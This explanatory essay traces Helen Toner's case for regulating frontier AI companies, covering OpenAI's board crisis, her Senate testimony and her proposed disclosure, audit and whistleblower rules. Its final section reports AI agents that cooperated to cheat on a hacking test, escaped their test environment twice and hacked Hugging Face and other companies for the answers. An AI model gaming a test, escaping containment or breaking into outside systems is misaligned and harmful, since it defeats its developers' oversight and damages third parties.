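# Helen Toner's argument that frontier AI companies cannot be left to govern themselves

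## How did Toner think about company accountability before she left OpenAI's board?

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on AI policy and national security. She is executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and she sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2021 to November 2023. Outside policy circles, people mostly know her as one of the four directors who voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Since then she has argued that a company's own safeguards fail once enough money is at stake, so governments have to set rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. She had already been writing about AI risk for years, and her earlier papers make a different, more modest case.

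Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company governs itself when it limits its own conduct through its board, legal structure, policies or promises, and no outside body can enforce those limits. One common form of self-governance is the voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that the company can change or drop without legal penalty. OpenAI (2019), for example, said that to avoid a competitive race it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then got nothing. The announcement did not name anyone who could hold the company to that promise.

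### From policy research to a board seat

Toner trained as a chemical engineer in Melbourne and moved into AI policy around 2016. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers, and then lived in Beijing to study the Chinese AI industry. In 2019 she helped found CSET. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, she described the centre as nonpartisan and "not primarily there to do advocacy". Its staff write for people in government, so her early papers are briefs about what policymakers could do and don't address how an AI company should arrange its board.

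The OpenAI seat was unpaid and part-time, and CSET remained her main job. She told 80,000 Hours that she was the only director with strong professional roots outside the West Coast, so her reputation did not depend on Silicon Valley's opinion of her. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September, Altman praised her "emphasis on safety", and Toner wrote that she strongly believed in the organisation's aim of building AI for everyone's benefit. People joining boards tend to say such things, so her statement is weak evidence of what she thought about the company's structure, though it fits what she later wrote about her hopes at the time.

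### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars, mainly for computing power, and that no existing legal form would let them raise it while serving the mission. So they created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company.

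The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees joined as limited partners, who shared in the returns without running the business, and they signed agreements that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times the money they put in, so an investor who contributed $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only those without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts.

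On paper, this is a fairly serious attempt to keep financial interests from influencing important decisions. By November 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion but, as Fortune (2023) reported, had no seat on the board. The Charter said the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest.

Humanity cannot sue, however, or vote out a director. The law firm Foley adds in *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) that the directors still owed the ordinary duties of any nonprofit board, and that the unusual structure may have complicated their duty of loyalty. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) find a conflict in the structures of both OpenAI and Anthropic: each company raises funds from people who want a profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how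 much of that profit to give up. Letting investors replace the board would have removed this conflict, but also most of the protection the structure provided.

OpenAI had also left itself room to change the arrangement. Its 2019 announcement said "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and described a company with around 100 employees that planned to concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products". Toner joined in 2021, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement that replaced the original in October 2025, a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls and whose shareholders own ordinary stock with no cap on returns. OpenAI made that change after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so "self-governance" is a slightly loose description of the company. State officials had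 some power over the nonprofit, but no comparable role in deciding when a model was safe to release.

### Why AI systems fail, and who should hear about it

Two months before she joined OpenAI's board, Toner and her CSET colleague Zachary Arnold published a policy brief about accidental harm from AI, as opposed to deliberate misuse. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) sorts failures into three types and illustrates them with invented cases, mostly based on real incidents.

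Failures of robustness happen when a system meets inputs unlike those its designers prepared it for. In one of their scenarios, millions of Americans rely on a phone app that checks for skin cancer. Its makers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, so it misses cancers on dark skin. Public health researchers discover this only years later, from a rise in late diagnoses. Failures of specification happen when a system pursues something subtly different from what people wanted. In another scenario, a chip factory sets its software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line, and the software wrecks the machines further up the line, because a packaging line that never starts cannot have an outage. Failures of assurance happen when people cannot properly monitor or control a system while it runs. In their example, a program sends New York's ambulances to a handful of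 overwhelmed hospitals, and the dispatchers don't intervene because they have seen its odd decisions turn out well before.

Arnold and Toner list five conditions that make such accidents more likely or worse. Four concern the technology and its users: complex systems, systems too fast for anyone to intervene, untrained or distracted operators, and a single model running in many places at once. The first on their list, competitive pressure, is the most relevant to company accountability. When holding back means losing profits or falling behind, they write, companies, militaries and governments become more likely to deploy faulty systems and to cut corners on testing and training. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus and that crashed twice, killing hundreds. The example complicates any simple lesson about regulation, because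 the government had certified the aircraft, and by their account the time pressure affected certification too.

Toner already thought in 2021 that competition makes companies less careful. She also thought that better technology and consumer pressure were "unlikely to do enough on their own" to fix this, and that policy had "an essential role to play". She and her co-author proposed quite mild policies. They asked the US government to fund safety research, build a national testbed where developers could stress-test their systems, and work with other countries, possibly including China.

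They also proposed a shared repository of reports on AI accidents and near misses, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation incidents and the centres through which companies and government exchange intelligence about cyberattacks. They reasoned that nobody can fix a kind of failure they have not heard of, and that companies have little reason to publicise embarrassing ones. The government could therefore protect commercial secrets in the reports, develop common reporting standards, "or even mandate disclosure of certain types of incidents". They presented this legal duty as the furthest of the options, whereas Toner's current proposals on incidents go further. While she was CSET's director of strategy, she was also listed as a voting board member of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

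The scenarios in this brief involve an electricity company, a shipping line, hospitals and the Air Force. Nearly all of these organisations use AI for some other business, and none trains general-purpose models. Arnold and Toner do not discuss boards, corporate structures or safety pledges, so the brief is not an early draft of her case against OpenAI. OpenAI evidently saw no threat in it, since its announcement of her appointment cited the paper and its call for sharing information about accidents as one of her credentials.

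### When to believe a company

*Decoding Intentions* is the paper that deals with AI companies' promises. Toner wrote it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels and published it through CSET in October 2023, while she was still on the board. It takes up a question from international relations, examining how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI and how others can tell whether they mean it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes the difficulty as "Talk is cheap".

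The authors' proposed answer is the costly signal, which the executive summary published by CSET defines as a statement or action that will cause the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. If two companies both promise to hold back a dangerous model but only one means it, outsiders can't tell which from the promise alone, because either company can make it without losing anything. An action distinguishes them if the sincere company can bear the loss involved and the insincere one would lose more than it gained from being believed. The authors distinguish four kinds of signal by when and how the sender incurs the loss.

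| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Publicly committing to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | From the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment runs on | Continuing to verify AI systems, or to account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Up front, though later actions can offset them | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

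Two of the paper's three case studies concern government signalling, one on military AI and the other on AI that respects democratic values. The third compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their language models.

In March 2023 OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how they had been tested. Researchers thought well of it, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a sign of the company's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", built on a model that its customers already used. Its popularity alarmed competitors, who tried to speed up or get round their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a fast-track "green lane" for products. They found this "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had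 said it wanted to avoid. They did not claim that OpenAI had intended it, but argued that actions a company never meant as signals can drown out its deliberate ones.

Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The authors classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost and concluded that the delay "enhanced the credibility of its commitments to AI safety". They believed Anthropic's motive was to promote good norms in the industry rather than to win a larger market share later.

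Reading Anthropic's delay as restraint requires some trust. A company may delay a product because it is unfinished, or because the company lacks the computing power to serve customers, and from outside these delays look much like restraint. "Decoding Intentions" itself warns that companies may weigh costs differently from governments. Even if the paper was right about Anthropic, the delay was evidence of the company's intentions at one moment and did not oblige it to wait the next time. Still, the comparison only makes sense if some voluntary acts by AI companies are credible, and Toner endorsed that premise in print a month before she left the board.

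The paper's examples of sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, which only a government can impose, and Toner did not argue that credible companies need no regulation. Altman objected to the paper as harmful to OpenAI. According to a New York Times report quoted by Mowshowitz (2023) in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Toner defended it as an academic study of how hard it is for the public to understand what countries and companies intend, which is a fair description.

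### "Cautiously optimistic"

While she was a director, Toner said little in public about whether OpenAI's own structure would work. In a comment in CSET's March 2023 newsletter on how freely developers should share powerful language models, she left the problem to "researchers and policymakers" and did not mention boards. That September, a journalist asked her on stage about her power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, she demurred, though the journalist conceded that he had worded the question badly.

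The clearest statement of Toner's earlier attitude is retrospective. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) recall that they joined "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's approach to self-governance "could offer a blueprint for responsible AI development". Tasha McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and left with Toner. They wrote this six months after losing a fight over control of the company, and early optimism suits their account. But nothing Toner published before November 2023 contradicts it, and it would have been odd for her to accept an unpaid seat on a board she expected to be useless.

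By 2024 Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI board member, believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Much of Toner's earlier writing is consistent with that view. She already held that competition leads organisations to cut corners and that markets will not correct this. Even the theory of costly signals is compatible with it, since a company can make a promise sincerely and then break it when keeping it becomes too expensive.

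Toner had to give up the hope that a board could hold a company to its mission under strong financial pressure, even when the board had formal control, a duty to the mission and no financial stake among its deciding members. She had wanted governments to fund research and collect accident reports, and she now wanted them to regulate the companies as well. She and McCauley extend the argument from OpenAI to every other frontier company in a single sentence, writing that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, "it would have been OpenAI". That step holds only if OpenAI was the most promising case available and failed because of the pressure of profit.

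## Why does she think a company's own safeguards fail, and does the OpenAI case show it?

The article that Toner and McCauley wrote for The Economist in May 2024 is short, and its argument comes down to five steps:

1. Advanced AI could do great good or great harm, and its effects will reach far beyond the shareholders of the companies that build it.
2. Those companies respond to profit incentives, and nobody should assume that these will always match the public good.
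3. If any company could have governed itself while building such systems safely, it was OpenAI, where a nonprofit with a public mission controlled the business.
4. OpenAI's arrangement was worth trying, but it didn't work.
5. So self-governance is unreliable under pressure from profit, and governments should start building effective rules now.

Most people would agree that AI matters to everyone and that profit sometimes conflicts with the public good. It is harder to tell whether the events at OpenAI were a failure of self-governance or something more ordinary, such as a board falling out with its chief executive.

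### How commercial pressure reaches safety work

Toner explained more fully why a company's own safeguards fail four months later, in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), submitted to a Senate subcommittee. She begins with the expense of frontier models, which require data centres costing billions of dollars, perhaps eventually hundreds of billions, so a company has to keep investors interested. It also has to compete for a small number of top researchers, who want to work wherever the most advanced research is happening, and get products to customers before its rivals do. If it slows down, it risks losing investors, researchers and customers to a faster competitor.

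This would matter less if there were an agreed standard a model had to meet before release, but Toner told the senators that none existed. Researchers had no settled way to measure a model's capabilities or risks, and she called the usual methods for making chatbots behave "bandaids". Someone who wants to delay a launch therefore can't cite a failed test that everybody accepts as a reason to move the planned date. In some companies, she said, the launch date ends up determining how much safety work gets done.

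When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Toner for examples, she gave two, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing. In the first, OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint "deployment safety board" to coordinate safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's models, but Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model behind its new voice assistant, the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. People inside the company complained that they had been unable to fully carry out the safety work it had promised.

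Toner testified under oath, but she was relaying public reports, and GPT-4o launched after she had left the board. The Indian release is the better evidence, because the companies had created a specific check and one of them bypassed it while preparing an important product. When Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's description of OpenAI's testing and outside reviews, Toner said one could accurately describe the company's activities that way. But she objected that the company alone decided how much testing and review was enough.

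The other witnesses described similar incentives. William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, said the company would promise customers a release date before working out the safety testing. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said people who work on safety struggle to win promotion because they can't point to the disasters that didn't happen. David Evan Harris, who had worked at Facebook, recalled that in 2018 it cut back on viral videos to improve the quality of the time people spent there, and TikTok drew viewers away. Facebook and Instagram then tried to win them back with similar videos.

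These witnesses were not a random sample, since Blumenthal introduced them all as people who had left companies over safety concerns. Still, Google and Facebook had no nonprofit board and were not run by Sam Altman, so this testimony can help support her claim about companies in general, which the OpenAI case can't do by itself.

### What Toner says the board was not told

Toner gave her most detailed public account of Altman's dismissal in an interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years he had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. By her account, the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman hadn't told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. He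 also gave them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, she said, and after "Decoding Intentions" came out in October 2023, he lied to other directors to try to get her removed.

That same month, by her account, two executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman either. They described "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documents. Toner said Altman had an innocent explanation for each incident, but the four directors eventually concluded they couldn't believe what he told them.

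The ChatGPT example has drawn the most attention and is probably the weakest, since hardly anyone foresaw that such a low-key release would succeed. The charge that the board received inaccurate information about safety processes is much more serious, because a board that relies on its chief executive for information can't supervise processes it is misinformed about. The public has Toner's word for this, and McCauley's for the general pattern, but hasn't seen the documents. In *Helen Toner*, an interview The Cognitive Revolution recorded in 2025, Toner said that her duty of confidentiality as a former director still limited what she could disclose, but that nothing she was holding back would dramatically change the picture. She also called a report that the board had acted on a letter about a research breakthrough "totally false".

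Toner says the directors dismissed Altman because they thought they could no longer oversee the company, not to stop a particular dangerous model.

### How the dismissal came undone

On Friday 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology founder Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. They had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% that day. Fortune (2023) put the loss in market value at nearly $47 billion, more than three times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

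Neuron Makers' *Five Days*, an unsigned online chronology, reports that investors led by Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital pressed the directors over the weekend to reverse their decision. On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and many OpenAI employees threatened to follow him there. More than 95% of the staff asked for his return and the board's resignation. A day later he had his job back. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favourable to Altman.

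Toner gave several reasons for the staff's revolt, only one of which is straightforwardly about profit. People inside the company heard that their only options were Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction. Some were about to make a lot of money by selling their shares to investors in a tender offer. Others cared about their colleagues and their work, or feared retaliation if they spoke against Altman.

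The directors' own mistakes also matter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, attributes the reversal to their failure to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. They also never gave the public a clear explanation. A commentary from the business school IMD described "an air of desperate amateurishness", a criticism that is harsh but has some basis.

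Better communication might have won over some of the staff, but it would not have changed the basic weakness of the board's position. The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, yet Microsoft could hire him and most of the workforce within days, leaving the nonprofit in control of very little. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, takes the directors' willingness to restore Altman rather than let the company dissolve as proof of good faith. That willingness also shows how little they could use their power without wrecking the organisation they were supposed to protect.

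### The review and the new board's reply

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary. Altman then rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

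Taylor and Summers relied on this review when they answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist at the end of May. They rejected the former directors' account and said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for more than eight months before ChatGPT's launch. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported. They were less combative on regulation, and pointed to OpenAI's discussions with government officials around the world.

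Their main evidence was WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not stem from worries about unsafe or insecure products, how fast OpenAI was moving, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. That list omits statements to the board, which were the substance of Toner's complaint. Altman's openness with the new directors also doesn't settle how he treated the old ones. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had neither shared the full report nor explained how the reviewers reached their conclusion. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale examined the allegations of lying and rejected them, or accepted them but considered them insufficient grounds for dismissal.

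The finding is a problem for the Economist article. If the directors weren't acting on a worry about product safety or the pace of development, the November 2023 dispute was over honesty rather than an unsafe release, and money then helped decide who won. Toner and McCauley could reply that a board can't oversee safety without honest reporting, and they did write that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of internal safety protocols. But OpenAI is still a less direct test of safety against profit than their article suggests.

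The later departures are closer to such a test. Sutskever and Jan Leike both left in May 2024. Leike had helped lead the "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By September the team no longer existed, and Saunders told the Senate under oath that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders, who had himself resigned that February, also said that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI or lose their equity. People who leave over a disagreement will naturally say their former employer's priorities were wrong. Still, a shortage of resources for safety research is what Toner's mechanism would predict, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Altman's honesty.

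### What the 2026 trial added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024. He accused them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, by which time Musk owned a competing AI company.

On 7 May the court heard parts of McCauley's recorded deposition. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. She listed the directors' concerns as Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders, and spoke of "repeated crisis events" stemming from his behaviour. She said the board had heard that others in the company were copying his dishonesty. Her testimony repeated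 under oath much of what Toner had said on a podcast, but it is only partly independent support because the two women were allies in the dispute.

Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that OpenAI became more focused on products during her years there. She had worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. At the end of 2024 she learned that the company was dissolving the team. She doubted that OpenAI could achieve its mission without that kind of work.

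The jury also heard from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no role in establishing whether the allegation was true.

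Altman and Brockman disputed the accusations in court. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to hurt a competitor and said Musk himself had supported creating a for-profit arm. They pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. He replied that it could have had more. The nonprofit gained a great deal from commercial success, but Toner's complaint was about who controls the company, and a rich nonprofit may still be unable to stop a product launch.

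On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins.

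The verdict therefore has almost no bearing on Toner's claim. It depended on what Musk already knew by 2021, two years before the board dismissed Altman, so neither side can cite it as a judgment on Altman's honesty or the company's safety practices. Even a ruling on the merits would have addressed a different question, because a company can respect the legal terms of a charitable trust and still be a poor judge of its own products.

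### From one company to a general rule

Toner and McCauley argue that self-governance can't *reliably* withstand the pressure of profit. They don't say that it always fails, which OpenAI's failure alone could not show. Their claim allows for some companies behaving well for years, and Toner had praised Anthropic for holding back a chatbot. But for a technology that might do severe and widespread damage, safeguards that usually work may not be good enough, and one clear failure under favourable conditions is real evidence against relying on them.

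How strongly the OpenAI case supports Toner's argument depends on why the board lost. Suppose that structures like OpenAI's hold either in 19 out of 20 serious confrontations or in only half, and that someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. A single failure is ten times as likely if the structures are weak, so this person should now be about 91% confident that they are. But suppose there was also an even chance that this board would have lost under any structure, because it was secretive and explained itself poorly. The failure then has a probability of 75% if such structures are weak and about 53% if they are strong, so the person should be only about 59% confident that they are weak. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the charge that the board was amateurish matters to Toner's argument.

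The premise that OpenAI was the company best placed to succeed is also questionable. Its formal structure was promising, since a nonprofit controlled it, returns were capped and most of its directors held no stake. But the directors worked part-time and relied on the chief executive for information, the employees had shares to sell, and a single partner had both the money and the motive to hire the entire staff. A company with a more conventional structure and less dependence on one investor might have been a better candidate. OpenAI's experience also gives little evidence of how well a board would do if it had its own staff, direct access to safety teams and a right to see test results.

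Better information would not solve everything, because every frontier company needs employees and investors, and no corporate charter can stop employees from resigning or oblige investors to provide the next round of funding. The general argument is therefore better supported by the mechanism in Toner's Senate testimony than by OpenAI's supposed status as the best case. If capital and talent go to whichever company moves fastest, and there is no accepted standard for when a model is safe enough, any board that wants to slow down will face similar pressure, however competent its members are.

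The conclusion that governments should step in also depends on their doing better than the companies. Regulators lack information and expertise too, and the officials who certified the Boeing 737 MAX also worked under time pressure. Toner acknowledged to the senators that she didn't know how soon human-level AI would arrive or how hard it would be to control, so she asked them to start with fairly light rules, many of which would mainly help the government find out what the companies were doing.

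## What rules does she propose, and how would each work?

Toner had set out most of these rules three weeks before the hearing, in an article for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, tried to reconcile two groups that wanted AI regulated. One worried mostly about future systems escaping human control. The other cared about harm from existing systems, such as surveillance, and tended to regard talk of extinction as hype. While they argued, lobbyists for the technology companies were gaining the advantage in Washington. Arnold and Toner therefore looked for policies that either group could support for its own reasons, and admitted that the result wasn't a complete plan for governing AI. None of their proposals directly gives an official the power to stop a company from training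 or releasing a dangerous model.

In her Senate testimony, Toner repeated the list, added protection for whistleblowers, and explained why she would start with these measures. Some people inside the companies expected AI to match human abilities within one to three years, others in 10 or 20. The companies told Congress that the science was too young for regulation. In her oral statement, which Hendrix transcribed, Toner replied that they were admitting they couldn't tell whether their systems were safe and asking for trust anyway.

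She wanted rules that would be worth having under any of these forecasts. If progress is slow, requiring companies to report test results takes some staff time and helps with existing problems. If progress is fast, the reports give the government a warning. This is a sensible way to hedge, provided somebody in government can understand the warning and act on it in time.

### Disclosure

Developers of "high-stakes" AI systems, including frontier models, would have to share information about training data, tests of a model's capabilities and safety, risk management, internal deployment, safety cases and real-world incidents. Internal deployment means a company's use of a model in its own work, including before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The information would go mainly to officials, because Toner mainly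 wanted to narrow the gap between what companies and the government know. She left open how much of it the public would see.

Her experience on OpenAI's board suggests how a disclosure rule could fail. The directors were entitled to information about safety but, by her account, still got inaccurate answers. An official reading a company's filing would be in a similar position, except that misleading the government can carry a legal penalty. A company could also comply without revealing much. Arnold and Toner pointed out that nobody had standardised the measures of a model's abilities and risks, so marketing staff could pick the flattering ones. A disclosure rule won't fix this unless somebody also decides which tests companies must report.

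Toner told the senators that Congress should start by writing into law the reporting requirements for advanced AI that the Commerce Department had just proposed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind that proposal, which he could not have done to an act of Congress.

### Incident reporting

Volunteers already collected public reports of AI failures, but they could find only what somebody had chosen to publish. Arnold and Toner wanted a public, government-funded tracking system with "investigatory powers", like the systems in aviation and cybersecurity. Companies would report failures to a public body, which could establish the cause so that other developers could avoid the same mistake.

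A legal duty to report would overcome the reluctance to publicise embarrassing failures that the two had noted in 2021, but it wouldn't make the reports candid. A useful report explains what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards failed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that this information would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

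One remedy is a safe harbour, which gives some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends trying this out. A safe harbour is in tension with another of Toner's proposals, clearer liability for harm, because the more protection a company gets for reporting an accident, the less it has to fear from causing one. Lawmakers could protect the report itself while leaving the company liable for the damage, though the company's lawyers might still advise it to write as little as possible.

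### Independent audits

In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to confidential information examines a company's models or practices. The auditor could then check whether the company's public statements were true. Toner called this a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency. It addresses her objection at the hearing that OpenAI alone decided how much safety testing was enough.

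Arnold and Toner suggested that federal agencies buy at least some kinds of AI only if an outside auditor had certified it, which would give companies a reason to hire auditors. Toner went further in her testimony and suggested requiring audits for some systems. To give auditors a reason to be strict, Arnold and Toner suggested that a federal authority license private auditors and check the quality of their work. Their model was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the private firms that audit American public companies.

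The threat of an auditor losing its licence matters because an auditor paid by the company it audits has an incentive to please that company. Accountants can check a company's books against established standards, but AI auditors would have few agreed measures of danger, and licensing can't fill that gap in the science. Early audits would probably be better at showing whether a company ran the tests it described than whether its model was safe.

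By August 2026 Congress had a bipartisan bill along these lines, the FRONTIER Act. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) explain in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that it would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They expect the bill to create a market for this expertise and eventually let insurers price the risk. California's legislature was advancing a framework for similar organisations by early September, according to an episode title of Mehta's *The AI Policy Podcast*.

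### Whistleblower protection

American whistleblower law mostly protects employees who report that their employer has broken a law. Few laws regulate how companies build AI models, so an engineer who thinks a company is rushing its safety tests may have nothing illegal to report. Toner asked Congress for "clear legal channels" through which employees could raise safety concerns that existing law doesn't cover. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified at the same hearing that employees also need to know whom to contact.

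Whistleblowers could reveal what a company's filings leave out, or what its managers never showed the auditor. How well this works depends largely on which concerns the law protects. Most employees will stay quiet if they must demonstrate a catastrophic danger to be protected, but companies will complain that protecting any disagreement about safety permits leaks of trade secrets. The agency that receives the complaints also needs staff who can tell a serious warning from a workplace quarrel.

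SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, provides some of this protection in California. It covers only employees whose jobs involve handling the most serious safety incidents, and protects them if they report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even when the company has broken no law. In May 2025, U.S. senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would apply nationally.

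### Powers that can grow

Toner also proposed three measures to make these rules more useful. She wanted public funding for AI safety research and for measurement science, meaning reliable ways to test what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. She wanted agencies to hire technical staff faster. A year later, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described expertise as still concentrated in a handful of companies, with government "playing catch-up". Finally, she wanted the law to settle who pays when AI causes harm. Arnold and Toner drew this idea from cybersecurity, where they thought years of unclear liability had left companies with too little reason to make their products secure.

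Toner also asked Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly". She cited if-then commitments as a template. These are promises to take a specified precaution once a model reaches a specified level of capability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the company will secure the model against theft before going further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published voluntary frameworks of this kind.

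Such a rule is attractive because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. But for a government to rely on it, somebody other than the company would have to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and somebody would need the power to enforce the precaution. Disclosure and audits could help with the decision. Enforcement would need a further law, which Toner's testimony leaves to Congress.

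### Agents that left their test environments

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were a hard test of these ideas. The company had been measuring its models' hacking skills by giving problems to AI agents, systems that can operate a computer by themselves. In May and June a group of agents began cooperating to cheat and eventually escaped the closed environment OpenAI had built for the test. Staff noticed and cleaned up, but the agents escaped again two days later, unnoticed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

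Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) by the think tank CSIS. An OpenAI security engineer later said the staff had learned of the second escape only from Hugging Face's announcement.

Freedman and Hadfield report that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, and that it found its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Meta disclosed a similar case. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, then sent the notice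 to a general public inbox, and later apologised.

Toner told the Washington Post that the companies were moving so fast they were "not taking the time to do things well". Toner (2026), *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, an opinion piece for Fortune, focused on the danger from unreleased models, which governments had overlooked. The White House had recently begun, in effect, to require safety tests before companies released their most advanced models, but one of the two models behind the attack hadn't been released, and the danger arose inside the company. She proposed running the existing tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on a company's best models, whether or not it plans to sell them. In the longer run, she suggested borrowing from banking, where teams of regulators called resident examiners work inside major banks, and from biology, where laboratories must meet stricter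 containment standards for more dangerous materials.

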